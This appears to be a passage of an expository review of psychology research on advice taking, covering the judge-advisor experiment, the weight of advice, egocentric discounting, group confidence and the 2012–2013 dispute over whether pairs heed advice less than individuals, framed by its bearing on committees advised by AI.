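# How groups and individuals differ in taking advice, and what this predicts for committees advised by AI

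## How experiments measure the use of advice

Research on advice taking studies how far people change a judgment after hearing someone else's. People usually move towards the other opinion, but less than its accuracy would justify. Nearly all of this work concerns people who decide alone. A smaller set of experiments, most of them since 2012, tests pairs and larger groups, which have usually moved less than individuals.

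The difference between groups and individuals matters in practice now that AI systems give advice. An AI that carries out orders is only as safe as those orders, and Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* even argues that obedience in an AI may be more dangerous than rebellion. One proposed remedy is an AI that also advises the people who give the orders. *AI for decision advice*, a first attempt by the research organisation Forethought to describe such an adviser, has the AI point out when a decision is more important than the question suggests, ask whether more people should be involved, and raise ethical considerations that the user has missed. This helps only if people heed the advice, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) report that people often ignore AI advice when it is accurate and rely on it too much when it is inaccurate. Many of the people whose orders matter most decide in groups,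 such as boards, committees or councils.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the design that most of this research uses. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they thought earlier work had overlooked decisions in which one person gives an opinion and another makes the final decision, as when a doctor advises a patient or a consultant advises a manager. Psychologists who studied group decisions mostly looked at groups of equals who settle on an answer together, and those who studied individual decisions left other people out.

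In this design, the judge is the person or group that makes the final judgment, and the adviser is the person, group or machine whose opinion the judge hears but need not follow. The judge first answers a question without help, usually with a number. The judge then sees the adviser's answer to the same question and gives a final answer, which may differ from the first.

In *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2019), for example, university students worked alone or in pairs, in separate rooms, on fifteen questions, such as the percentage of households that own pets or the population of Hamburg. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. They then copied their answers onto a sheet for another participant or pair, received a similar sheet in return, and went through all fifteen questions again. Everyone started with a bonus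 of 30 euros and lost one euro for every ten percentage points (or ten per cent, depending on the question) by which the final estimates missed the truth, so ignoring good advice cost them money.

In these experiments, the judge gets a number and perhaps a line about who produced it, but no supporting argument. Many studies have no live adviser, and the experimenter shows the judge figures from a computer or an earlier session. According to Treffenstädt, Sniezek and Buckley wanted this design because it separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the social encounter. However, the standard experiment leaves out persuasion, which is a good part of what an adviser does in a meeting.

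### The weight of advice

Researchers express the judge's response as the weight of advice, using a formula that they usually credit to Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first guesses that 40% of households own a pet, hears an adviser say 60%, and settles on 45%. The judge has moved 5 of the 20 points between the two estimates, so the weight on the advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25. A judge who stays at 40 scores 0, one who moves halfway to 50 scores 0.5, and one who switches to 60 scores 1.

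A judge's final estimate can fall outside the range between their first estimate and the advice. A judge who drops from 40 to 35 after hearing 60 scores −0.25, and one who overshoots to 70 scores 1.5. Researchers commonly reset negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, which affects few answers. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) repeats an estimate of perhaps under 5% from a 2006 review by Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal. In the three studies by Schultze and colleagues, the share was 5.2%, 3.9% and 2.8%. The score is undefined when the adviser gives the same number as the judge, because the denominator is zero. Schultze and colleagues excluded these cases, which made up between 4.3% and 5.6% of the total.

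The weight a judge gives to advice cannot be calculated when the advice equals the judge's first estimate. Leaving out these cases is reasonable, but it ignores what advice can do other than shift an estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments on how the weight depends on the gap between the advice and the first estimate. Judges gave less weight to advice that was very far from their first estimate or very near it. Near advice often left the estimate unchanged but raised the judge's confidence, and nearer advice raised it more. A weight of zero can therefore mean that the judge dismissed the advice or took it as confirmation.

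An average across judges can also hide what individual judges did. If seven judges in ten ignore the advice and three adopt it outright, the mean weight is 0.3, although nobody moved 30% of the way. In four experiments by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, cited in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015), judges did keep their own estimate or adopt the advice outright in close to half of all cases. They averaged the two numbers in about 20% and used some other mixture in the rest. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) covers over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and reports compatible results. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but the studies varied widely. In some, judges declined the advice more often than they compromised.

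### Why a second opinion helps

The statistics of averaging provide the standard for calling a weight of 0.3 too low. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) gives a pair of examples in which two people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100.

Suppose the true value is 100 and the two estimates are 110 and 120. Their errors are 10 and 20, so picking one at random gives an expected error of 15. The average, 115, is also off by 15, so averaging does no better than picking at random.

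In the other case they say 110 and 80. The errors are again 10 and 20, so a random pick still has an expected error of 15, but the average is 95, which is off by only 5. The errors partly cancel because the estimates lie on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll, in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call bracketing. The average's error is never larger than the expected error of a random pick, and it is smaller when the two estimates bracket the truth.

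Averaging can improve a judge's estimate even when the adviser is less accurate than the judge. If the true value is 100 and the judge says 110, Herzog and Hertwig's analysis shows that averaging reduces the judge's error whenever the advice lies between 70 and 110. Advice that errs in the opposite direction from the judge's estimate can therefore be off by almost three times as much and still help.

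How often estimates bracket the truth depends on where the errors come from. Suppose each estimate is the truth plus an error *b* that everybody makes and a random error, with variance σ², that differs from person to person. The expected squared error of one estimate is then *b*² + σ². For the average of two estimates it is *b*² + σ²/2, if their random errors are independent. If *b* is zero, averaging halves the expected squared error. If *b* is 30 and σ is 10, averaging reduces it by only 5%, from 1,000 to 950.

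Two ideas from this analysis, independence and shared bias, recur in the dispute over groups. Estimates are independent when their random errors are unrelated, as we would expect if neither person has heard the other's number. If the random errors correlate with coefficient ρ, the second term becomes σ²(1 + ρ)/2, and the benefit of averaging shrinks to nothing as ρ approaches 1. Shared bias is the common error *b*, which most people make in the same direction and averaging cannot remove.

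Working separately keeps people from influencing each other's estimates, but it doesn't remove a bias they already share. Schultze and colleagues took first estimates from people who had worked alone, paired the estimates at random on a computer, and counted how often the truth fell between the two. This happened in 49% of pairings on questions chosen for low shared bias, about what a coin toss would give. It happened in 9% of pairings on the percentage questions, and in 1% on questions where nearly everyone errs in the same direction.

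Averaging two estimates can reduce error even when they seldom fall on either side of the true value. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events. Averaging a student's estimate with that of a random fellow student reduced the error by 7.1 percentage points, although the two estimates bracketed the true date in only 17.6% of cases. Averaging a student's first and second guesses reduced the error by just 0.3 points, since a person who guesses again mostly draws on the same knowledge.

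How much weight the advice deserves then depends on who is more accurate. For a judge and an adviser whose estimates are independent and free of bias, Bednarik and Schultze derive the best weight as

σ²(judge) / (σ²(judge) + σ²(adviser))

where σ² is the variance of each one's errors. Equal variances give 0.5. If the judge's variance is three times the adviser's, the advice should get 0.75. The formula never gives a weight of exactly 0 or 1 as long as both sides make some errors. It does assume that the judge knows the ratio, and judges seldom do. Bednarik and Schultze show that plain averaging beats an attempt at fine weighting when the difference in ability is small or hard to see. For two people drawn from the same population with nothing to tell them apart, 50% is therefore the usual standard. The same reasoning gives a pair with one adviser a benchmark of 33%, because the adviser is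 then one voice among three, though researchers have disagreed about when it applies.

### Egocentric discounting

Individual judges mostly give advice a weight below 0.5. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* reports that Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review put the typical weight at 0.2 to 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and estimated the weight at 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. This shortfall is called egocentric discounting, the tendency to give advice less weight than its accuracy deserves relative to one's own opinion.

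The average weight of 0.39 covers wide variation. Among the datasets in the meta-analysis, one on life expectancy in different countries had a mean weight of 0.16, and one on a car purchase had 0.71. What judges had heard about the adviser predicted the weight, but age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture did not. Judges gave 32% to advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% where the description was neutral, and 48% where it suggested good advice. Even 48% is below the ideal, because 50% is the standard for an adviser who is the judge's equal, and a better adviser should get more. Bailey and colleagues also found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. If so, people discount advice somewhat more than 0.39 implies.

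It is harder to tell from these data whether judges respond to how accurate the advice is or to how good it sounds. Bailey and colleagues could code actual accuracy for only 35% of their effects and left it out of the main model. Older experiments are not encouraging. Treffenstädt cites a 1995 study by Joa Sang Lim and Marcus O'Connor in which people discounted statistical forecasts that were better than their own, even when they learned the outcomes.

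Why judges favor their own estimates is only partly understood. One explanation is that they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's, so their own looks better supported. Another is that they believe they are better than other people at the task. A third is that they anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little from it, but Treffenstädt concludes that studies comparing the explanations give this one less support.

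Soll and Albert Mannes tested the two remaining explanations, access to reasons and a belief in one's own superiority, in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011). Participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimates but averaged when they combined other people's estimates, although they received the same feedback about past accuracy in both conditions. Neither explanation adequately accounted for the extra weight that participants gave themselves, so having a stake in one of the estimates seems to matter in some other way.

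Judges may also discount advice because many people do not see what averaging is for. In the experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, participants commonly believed that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the typical estimate. This mistake became less common when the experimenters made bracketing easier to see. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) add that people tend to undervalue independent opinions when these conflict, and to gain some confidence from agreement that arose only because the opinions were not independent. If that is right, judges discount advice most readily when it could correct them.

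The experiment itself may also contribute, since it makes the judge commit to a number before the advice arrives. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* describes three studies in which people estimated the calories in various foods. Some could form their own estimate before seeing the advice, while others had to suspend judgment. Suspending judgment made people less egocentric and more accurate. Some real decision-makers have a firm view before they consult anyone and others have none, and the standard weights describe the first group better.

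Discounting advice may not be a mistake. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* acknowledges that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that too much trust can seriously harm them outside the laboratory. A habit of caution that loses them a few euros in an experiment may be sensible in everyday life. This is a plausible account of where the habit comes from, but a judge who discounts advice from a competent and honest adviser still loses accuracy.

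People also give advice some weight for reasons other than its quality. Harvey and Fischer trained participants to low, medium or high skill at a task and then offered them advice. Even the experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because people dislike rejecting help altogether. Participants also took more from advisers with more experience than themselves, as they would if they wanted to be accurate. Harvey and Fischer name sharing responsibility as a further motive, and a committee might well consult an adviser for that reason alone.

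### Where the group comes in

Groups can enter a judge-advisor experiment in more than one place, and results from one arrangement say little about another.

A group can be the adviser. In *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, Mannes gave individual judges the opinions of groups and asked how they valued them. The judges rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones. The experiment tested whether individuals appreciate the wisdom of crowds, and it did not require the groups to revise their opinions.

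A chief executive who listens to six department heads and then decides alone is still one judge, with six advisers. The closest laboratory study is Ilan Yaniv and Maxim Milyavsky's *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, in which one judge saw two, four or eight opinions at once. The judges heavily discounted opinions far from their own. They still gained accuracy from the advice, though less than they could have.

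The experiments that matter for a committee advised by AI are those in which a group is the judge. Two or more people agree on a first estimate, hear an outside opinion, and then agree on a final estimate. The formula for the weight of advice is the same as for individuals, but uses the group's joint estimates. How much weight the group should give the advice depends on whether its members had already corrected one another's errors or talked each other into the same one. There is much less evidence on such groups than on individuals. Bailey and colleagues excluded the 23 effects they found in which a pair or larger group was the judge, so their figure of 0.39 describes people deciding alone.

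## What was known about group confidence and outside information before 2012

Before 2012, psychologists had only indirect evidence suggesting that groups might resist outside advice. Some studies had found that people grow more confident when they make a judgment together or discuss it. Others had found that groups whose members agree look mainly for information that supports their view. If both findings hold generally, a group that has just settled on an answer should give outside advice little weight, since people who feel sure have little reason to move towards someone else's estimate.

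### Confidence in group judgments

Janet Sniezek, who later introduced the judge-advisor experiment with Timothy Buckley, published an early test of group confidence with Rebecca Henry in 1989. According to Allwood, Granhag and Strömwall's *Effects of dyadic work organization on realism in confidence judgments*, participants worked both alone and in groups of three. They estimated how often each of 15 causes of death occurs in the US population and gave a range that they were 99% sure contained the true figure. The groups were more accurate than the individuals. They also gave narrower ranges, which Sniezek and Henry took as a sign of greater confidence.

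A more accurate group is justified in being somewhat more confident, and it is hard to say whether these groups were too confident. *Group deliberation*, a set of course notes by Collins, says their ranges were too narrow by about as much as individuals' ranges. Allwood and colleagues are more cautious, because Sniezek and Henry did not compute calibration, the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. The clearest sign of overconfidence is that, according to Collins, 98% of participants believed their group's judgments were in the more accurate half of all the groups'. People who think this would presumably expect little from another group's opinion.

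In Salem Press's account of experiments by Sniezek and her colleagues, groups were far more accurate than individuals but only somewhat more confident. Some groups also settled on a number outside the range of their members' own estimates. Averaging those estimates could not produce such a number, so discussion must have influenced the result, for better or worse.

Outperforming a typical individual is also a fairly weak test of a group. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions*, 324 undergraduates in groups of 3, 7 or 11 made estimates on four problems and gave one another feedback, either face to face or in writing. The average of separate estimates by randomly pooled individuals was somewhat more accurate than the estimates of either the face-to-face or the written-feedback groups.

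How confident pairs are seems to depend largely on how the two people work together. In a 1990 study by Carl Martin Allwood, pairs answering general knowledge questions were more confident than individuals but no more accurate. In two of his later studies, participants answered alone and then in pairs, and they were less overconfident in pairs. One of these studies, which used questions about a short film, also included pairs who worked together from the start, and these pairs were less well calibrated than those whose members had first answered alone.

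Members of an independent pair write down separate answers before they talk, while members of a dependent pair start by talking. This contrast comes up again in later research on advice. Allwood and colleagues gave 60 pairs 80 two-choice questions. The independent pairs, whose members had also rated their confidence alone, were somewhat better calibrated than the dependent pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overconfidence went up when members chose an answer together and then rated their confidence privately before agreeing on a joint rating.

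### Why talking can raise confidence

People may talk to others before a decision because they want information. In a survey that Allwood and colleagues cite, 91% of university students said they sought advice when making important decisions. In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, Heath and Gonzalez (1995) tested whether people use conversation to get information. Participants talked with others and then made the final decision alone.

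Two of Heath and Gonzalez's studies used sports predictions. Discussion made people more confident, but it did not improve their accuracy, their calibration, or their ability to be surer of right answers than of wrong ones. Heath and Gonzalez also used dilemmas from older research on how discussion changes people's willingness to take risks. If people use discussion to collect information, they should switch, or at least become less sure, when everyone else disagrees with them. Participants in that position often did neither.

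Heath and Gonzalez propose that conversation serves more as "rationale construction" than as a way to collect information. People who have to explain a prediction look for reasons in its favor, usually find some, and search much less thoroughly for reasons against it. The prediction then looks better supported, so their confidence can rise even though nobody has supplied a new fact. In their third study, participants worked alone to build a case for their position, and their confidence also rose.

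Heath and Gonzalez call that last test preliminary, but other results fit it. Allwood and Pär Anders Granhag found in 1996 that pairs were poorly calibrated when their only interaction was one member giving an argument for the chosen answer. Rating confidence twice is a less likely explanation, since individuals in the same research who did so for the same answers showed no effect.

If this account is right, making a joint judgment should raise confidence almost automatically, because each member has to justify an estimate to the other. Heath and Gonzalez did not test this prediction. Their participants made the final choice individually, and the people they talked to were also their only source of other opinions.

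### Groupthink and its evidence

The best-known theory of how groups shut out information is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1972. Janis proposed that in a close-knit group, the wish to agree can keep members from considering the alternatives realistically. EBSCO's *Groupthink* traces much of the theory to case studies of political groups that advised four US presidents.

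An article in The Psychologist by one of the theory's critics summarizes the faults Janis listed in how such groups decide. The group discusses only a few options. Once it has picked one, its members ignore new information about the risks and avoid hearing what was good about the rejected options. They make little use of experts, and they are so confident of success that they prepare no fallback. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, adds that members fear bringing in outsiders who have other information. On this theory, a cohesive group might not ask for advice, and would heavily discount any it received.

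Janis's evidence is limited because he relied on case studies and did not write about experiments or surveys. Anyone who knows that a decision ended in disaster can easily find faults in the meetings that led to it, and might have overlooked the same faults had things gone well. A case study also cannot show what the president or any one adviser would have done alone with the same information, which is the comparison that matters for advice taking. When Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari surveyed groups in 1986, they found no significant effect of groupthink symptoms or of defective decision making on how well the groups performed.

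Psychologists tried to test groupthink theory in the laboratory. Esser (1998) reviewed the historical cases and the experiments in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, called the empirical literature small but growing, and thought the theory had considerable value as a source of ideas. According to EBSCO, most critics want to reformulate the theory and some want to abandon it. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, which introduced a journal issue on the subject, notes that the contributors held the full range of opinions while relying on the same evidence. Because that evidence has been used to support such different conclusions, it is a weak basis for predicting what a committee will do with an outside opinion.

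### What like-minded groups choose to read

*Biased information search in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues, 2000) reports three experiments on whether groups prefer to read material that supports their view. *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) explains the procedure. A group makes a preliminary choice, such as which of two countries a company should invest in. The experimenter then offers further material, such as experts' evaluations, with a one-sentence summary of each item that shows whether it supports or contradicts the group's choice. The group decides together which items everyone will read.

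Both individuals and groups preferred material that supported the option they favored. Groups made more one-sided requests when more of their members had chosen the same option before the discussion. The second experiment found the same with managers.

The third experiment tested whether like-minded groups simply add up their members' biases by comparing each group's requests with those its members had made individually. Groups that agreed from the start were more one-sided than their members' own requests would predict, and groups that had disagreed were less so. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute the difference to higher commitment and confidence in the like-minded groups. Schulz-Hardt (1999), in *Selective information search and group heterogeneity*, likewise found that groups with mixed preferences were less confident and less biased. The pattern does not seem to be limited to large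 groups, since Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, base a similar summary on groups of two to seven people.

Kerschreiter and colleagues asked whether like-minded groups can seek out opposing material when they need it. They put trainee sergeants at a German naval college into 44 groups of three, whose members agreed on whether Germany should replace conscription with a professional army. After a ten-minute discussion, some groups learned that they would have to justify their decision in an essay. The others learned that they would have to rebut arguments against it, which is easier after reading them. Each group could request any of ten articles, five on each side.

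The sergeants asked for an average of 2.34 supporting articles and 0.86 opposing ones, and it made no reliable difference whether they expected to justify their decision or rebut objections. The expected task did matter in a parallel experiment, in which 41 groups of school students considered whether to shorten their schooling by a year. Students who expected to justify their decision requested about one and a half more supporting than opposing articles, while those who expected to rebut objections requested roughly equal numbers of each. A further experiment suggested that confidence explained the difference. Moderately confident groups adjusted their reading to the task, while highly confident groups preferred supporting articles whatever the task was.

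Confidence and the search for information are thus connected, and the evidence for this is better than what Janis had. But requesting an article is different from acting on it. The sergeants and students never read the articles they requested, because the sessions ended once the groups had handed in their request forms. A group that would never have requested an opposing opinion might still take it seriously if somebody presented it. These results also don't suggest that groups are always worse than individuals, since disagreement made groups more balanced than their own members.

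### Two people who disagree

*Two to Tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011) came closest to measuring advice taking in pairs. Participants estimated quantities in up to four rounds. They first estimated alone, then saw their partner's estimate and could revise their own. Next, the two had to agree on a joint estimate, and finally each could give an individual estimate again. The second round works like a judge-advisor experiment in which each partner advises the other.

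In the first study, 66 Israeli business students estimated nine statistics, such as a family's monthly spending on food, and lost money for errors. After seeing their partner's estimate, they moved 30.4% of the way towards it, well within the usual range for individuals. They were also more likely to favor their own estimate when the two estimates were further apart.

Minson and colleagues explain this by naïve realism, people's assumption that they see things as they are, and so anyone who disagrees must be mistaken or biased. Estimates that are far apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides of the true value, so people discount their partner's estimate most when averaging the two could help most.

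Estimates became more accurate when partners had to agree. A typical first estimate was wrong by a factor of about 2.4. Seeing the partner's number reduced this to 2.1, about what averaging would have achieved, and agreeing on a joint estimate reduced it to just under 2. Half of the pairs reached their joint estimate by talking, and the other half by exchanging written numbers until they matched. Both groups improved, but the pairs who talked improved more. Their advantage came from questions on which both partners had erred in the same direction, where they could work out which number was better. The pairs who only exchanged numbers gained almost nothing on those questions.

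This seems to conflict with Heath and Gonzalez, whose participants did not become more accurate by talking. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because one person may know roughly what a family spends on food and can tell the other, but nobody knows who will win next week's game. Minson and colleagues also required each pair to agree on one number, while Heath and Gonzalez let each participant give their own answer.

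Feedback did little to move people towards their partner's answer. In the second study, 38 pairs answered ten questions, and some pairs learned the correct answer after each one. Those pairs moved 27.5% of the way towards their partner's number, against 26.6% for pairs who got no feedback. The students did respond to the correct answers, moving 33.9% of the way after a question on which their partner had been closer and 23.6% after one on which they had been closer themselves. But being closer on one question did not predict being closer on the next, so adjusting in this way did not help.

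For the third study, Minson and colleagues recruited 18 couples of competitive ballroom dancers, who had danced together for 6.6 years on average. The dancers watched a video of their own waltz and estimated how five professional judges would score it on seven aspects, on a scale up to 100. They expected 50.6 on average and got 29.5. They moved 34% of the way towards their partner's estimates, but neither that nor the discussion made them more accurate. The average error was 23.2 points both at the start and after the couples had agreed on joint scores. Always averaging the two partners' estimates would have lowered it only to 22.6, because nearly all of the error was bias that the partners shared. The study did not offer the couples an outside opinion, though an outsider without their optimism could have helped them far more than they could help each other.

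The fourth study concerns rationale construction. Before revising their estimates, 61 pairs wrote down either three reasons for their own numbers or three questions about their partner's. The questions went unanswered, so the pairs who asked them had less information than those who exchanged reasons. They nevertheless moved slightly further towards their partner's estimates (36.2% against 34.3%), and their joint estimates then improved on their revised individual ones, which did not happen among the pairs who gave reasons. The result on joint estimates is more interesting, because the difference in how far people moved was small and faded over the course of the task. Minson and colleagues suggest that people who have just justified their numbers have less fruitful discussions afterwards.

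### The comparison nobody had made

None of this work examined how a group that has agreed on an estimate responds to an opinion from outside the group. In *Two to Tango*, the only other opinion each person heard was their partner's. Sniezek and Henry measured groups' confidence but gave them no advice.

The existing explanations also concerned particular kinds of groups. Janis blamed cohesion, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups chose the most one-sided reading when their members had agreed from the start. Both explanations imply that two strangers with different first estimates should be fairly open to a third opinion. Rationale construction gives a reason to doubt this, since strangers also have to justify their numbers to each other before they can agree on one.

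If such a pair gave advice little weight, that alone would not show that judging jointly changes how people use advice, because the right weight for a pair may be 33% rather than 50%. Testing this would require giving individuals and newly formed pairs the same questions and the same kind of advice, then comparing how far they move toward the advice and how accurate their final answers are. Minson and Jennifer Mueller published such an experiment in 2012.

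## The 2012 experiment with pairs and the 2013 dispute over its meaning

Minson and Mueller considered two possible outcomes for their experiment. Two people who agree on a number have usually both compromised, so they might be more willing to change it than a person who reached it alone. Alternatively, working together might make them more confident in their number and less open to anyone else's. Minson and Mueller thought the second outcome more likely, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where both then worked. *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), which reports the result, was still the only published study of advice taking in groups seven years later.

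### The experiment

The 252 participants estimated nine percentages about US geography, population and commerce, such as the share of Americans who own pets and the share of members of Congress who are Catholic. Some worked alone and some in pairs. The pairs started talking straight away, so all were dependent pairs. Minson and Mueller chose this arrangement because people often make joint judgments that way outside the laboratory.

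After the first round, each judge saw the estimates of another individual or another pair and could then revise its own. Individuals and pairs could each have either kind of adviser, which made four conditions. Comparing only pairs advised by pairs with individuals advised by individuals would have changed both the judge and the adviser, so a difference could have come from either. Minson and Mueller mentioned only that comparison in a draft abstract from 2011. The statistics in the later dispute imply that the full experiment had 92 individuals and 80 pairs as judges.

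The payment scheme is a little unclear. The Association for Psychological Science's press release *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes a $30 bonus for each of the two rounds, less $1 for every percentage point by which an answer missed the truth. That deduction can hardly have applied to each of the nine answers separately, because an average error of just over three points would have used up the whole bonus. Schultze and colleagues, who described their own scheme as similar, deducted one euro for every ten points, and a deduction of about that size is more plausible for the original experiment too. Under any of these schemes, people who ignored good advice lost money.

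Participants also rated how sure they were of each estimate. Schultze and colleagues, who copied the question from the original experiment, asked how confident people were that they had come within ten percentage points of the truth. The members of each pair gave separate ratings, which the researchers averaged.

### What the pairs did with advice

Individuals gave the advice an average weight of 32.3%, and pairs gave it 19.5%. If both had first estimated 40 and an adviser had said 60, the average individual would have moved to about 46.5 and the average pair to about 44. The individuals' average weight was a little below the 39% that Bailey and colleagues found across the field. Whether the advice came from one person or two made almost no difference to individuals or pairs.

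A low average weight on advice need not be a fault, since a judge who adopts good advice and rejects bad advice could have one and still do very well. Minson and Mueller checked for this and found that pairs, who revised their estimates less than individuals did, were no better at telling whether their own estimate or the adviser's was more accurate.

Pairs were also more confident than individuals, and Minson and Mueller concluded from a mediation analysis that confidence explained why pairs gave advice less weight. In this kind of analysis, researchers first check that working in a pair goes with both higher confidence and a lower weight of advice. They then compare pairs and individuals who are equally confident. If the gap in the weight of advice shrinks, confidence statistically accounts for the part that disappeared. The 2011 abstract describes the mediation as full, while the published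 abstract omits that word.

The researchers considered a rival explanation, that partners ignore outsiders to keep the peace with each other. Participants rated how cohesive their team was, and these ratings were unrelated to their use of advice. This is some evidence against applying Janis's account of groupthink to pairs like these, though strangers who meet for one session have little cohesion to protect.

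The experiment did not manipulate confidence, so the mediation result is a correlation. Pairs who knew more about a question may have been both more confident and less in need of advice. Later replications found that confidence explained only a small part of the difference between pairs and individuals. Even full mediation would not show that the pairs made a mistake, since two people who have pooled their knowledge have some reason to be more confident than one.

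When the 2011 abstract appeared online, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested another mechanism in a comment: two people who have just agreed can think of even more reasons for their view than one person can. Minson doubted that access to reasons was the cause, given Soll and Mannes's results with individuals. In Minson's unpublished work, people who had to consider a peer's reasons discounted the peer's estimate more, because they thought the reasons were poor.

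Mercier and Minson both expected the timing of advice to matter. Mercier thought that advice might carry more weight if it arrived before the discussion, because it would often support one partner's view and that partner could then argue for it. Minson agreed that the result would be different, but expected it to look like anchoring, with the pair's estimate drawn towards the first number mentioned. The 2012 experiment tested neither idea, since the pairs always received advice after they had agreed on an estimate.

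### What it cost them

The Association for Psychological Science calls the pairs' first estimates marginally more accurate than the individuals', while Schultze and colleagues describe the difference as not significant. After the second round, pairs who had seen another pair's estimates were on average no more accurate than individuals who had seen another individual's, so estimates that drew on four people were about as accurate as those that drew on two.

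Minson and Mueller then calculated that if the pairs had moved as far towards the advice as the individuals did, their final estimates would have been significantly more accurate. The "cost" in the paper's title refers to this lost accuracy. Minson put the lesson strongly in the press release: "The collaborative process itself is the problem."

The calculation shows that the pairs used too little advice, but not that they used it worse than individuals, because individuals who moved 32% of the way would also have gained from moving further. Deciding which used advice worse requires knowing how far pairs and individuals should each have moved. Minson and Mueller had measured both against the same standard, and their critics objected to that.

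### The equal-weight objection

In a letter to the same journal in 2013, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt argued that groups give outside opinions less weight because they should. They reasoned that when nobody knows who is more accurate, every person's opinion deserves the same weight, so a lone judge should give a single adviser's opinion 50% of the weight, but a pair should give it only 33%. In general, if *n* people receive advice from *m* people, the equal-weight benchmark for that advice is *m*/(*n* + *m*).

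They worked this out for each of the four conditions and subtracted the weight that judges had really given.

| Judge | Adviser | Equal-weight benchmark | Observed weight | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Pair | 50.0% | 19.9% | 30.1 points |
| Pair | Individual | 33.3% | 19.1% | 14.2 points |
| Individual | Pair | 66.7% | 33.2% | 33.5 points |
| Individual | Individual | 50.0% | 31.6% | 18.4 points |

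All four shortfalls were significantly above zero, so both pairs and individuals discounted advice. Averaged over the two kinds of adviser, pairs fell 22 points short and individuals 26, a difference that was no longer significant (p = 0.40).

In the same data, the individuals had moved about 13 points further than the pairs, but the benchmark for individuals is about 17 points higher. The gap was therefore no larger than it should have been. Schultze and colleagues later made the same point with proportions. With one adviser, the benchmark for a pair is two thirds of the benchmark for an individual, and the pairs' actual weight was 60% of the individuals', which is close to two thirds.

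Instead, both kinds of judge fell further short of the benchmark when the adviser was a pair (about 32 points) than when it was an individual (16 points), and this difference was highly significant. The shortfall grows because, as the table shows, the benchmark goes up by 17 points when the adviser changes from one person to two, while the observed weight goes up by about one. In the critics' view, judges seemed to understand that their own estimate was worth more when two people had made it, but they did not give an adviser's estimate the same credit. This fits poorly with the experiment by Mannes in which individuals rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones.

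The reanalysis supports "no clear difference" better than the critics' stronger claim that pairs and individuals discounted advice equally. With standard deviations of around 30 points, as in the figures the critics used, the data are compatible with individuals falling short of the benchmark by some 13 points more than pairs, and also with pairs falling short by some 5 points more than individuals. If the observed weight is divided by the benchmark instead of subtracted from it, pairs gave advice 40% and 57% of the benchmark weight, and individuals gave it 50% and 63%, which makes pairs slightly worse. Neither measure reproduces the large gap reported in 2012, and which group does slightly worse depends on the measure.

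The more serious weakness in the critics' argument is the premise that two people who agree on a number have contributed two opinions. The critics relied on earlier research in which groups did at least as well as the average of their members' individual judgments. Unlike Minson and Mueller's pairs, the group members in most of that research had written down their own estimates before they talked.

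In the 2011 exchange with Mercier, Minson had made nearly the same argument as the critics, explaining that pairs are more accurate partly because they draw on two estimates rather than one. Minson wrote that even partners who only traded numbers until they agreed would beat an individual. By 2013, Minson and Mueller had examined how accurate their pairs were, and they took the opposite position.

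### The reply

Their answer appeared alongside the objection. They argued that people who talk before they have formed a view come to share a perspective, and that whatever one partner then contributes already reflects the other's influence. The pair therefore doesn't hold two independent opinions. They supported this with two calculations from the 2012 data.

For the first, they took the condition in which individuals advised individuals and averaged each judge's first estimate with the adviser's. This gives the estimates that pairs would have made if their members had worked separately and averaged their answers. The real pairs did worse, with an average error of 40.4 against 34.4 for the averaged individuals (p < 0.03).

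The letter gives these figures in percentage points, but that unit is doubtful. When Schultze and colleagues asked their own participants the same nine questions in German, the typical error was about 16 points. An average error of 40 points is hard to produce on a scale from 0 to 100, where somebody who answers 50 every time can never be off by more than 50. The regression coefficient for the difference was 0.060, so the analysis probably used a scale on which 40.4 is 0.404. An error expressed as a share of the true value would fit. Whatever the unit, the real pairs' error was about 17% higher than that of the averaged individuals.

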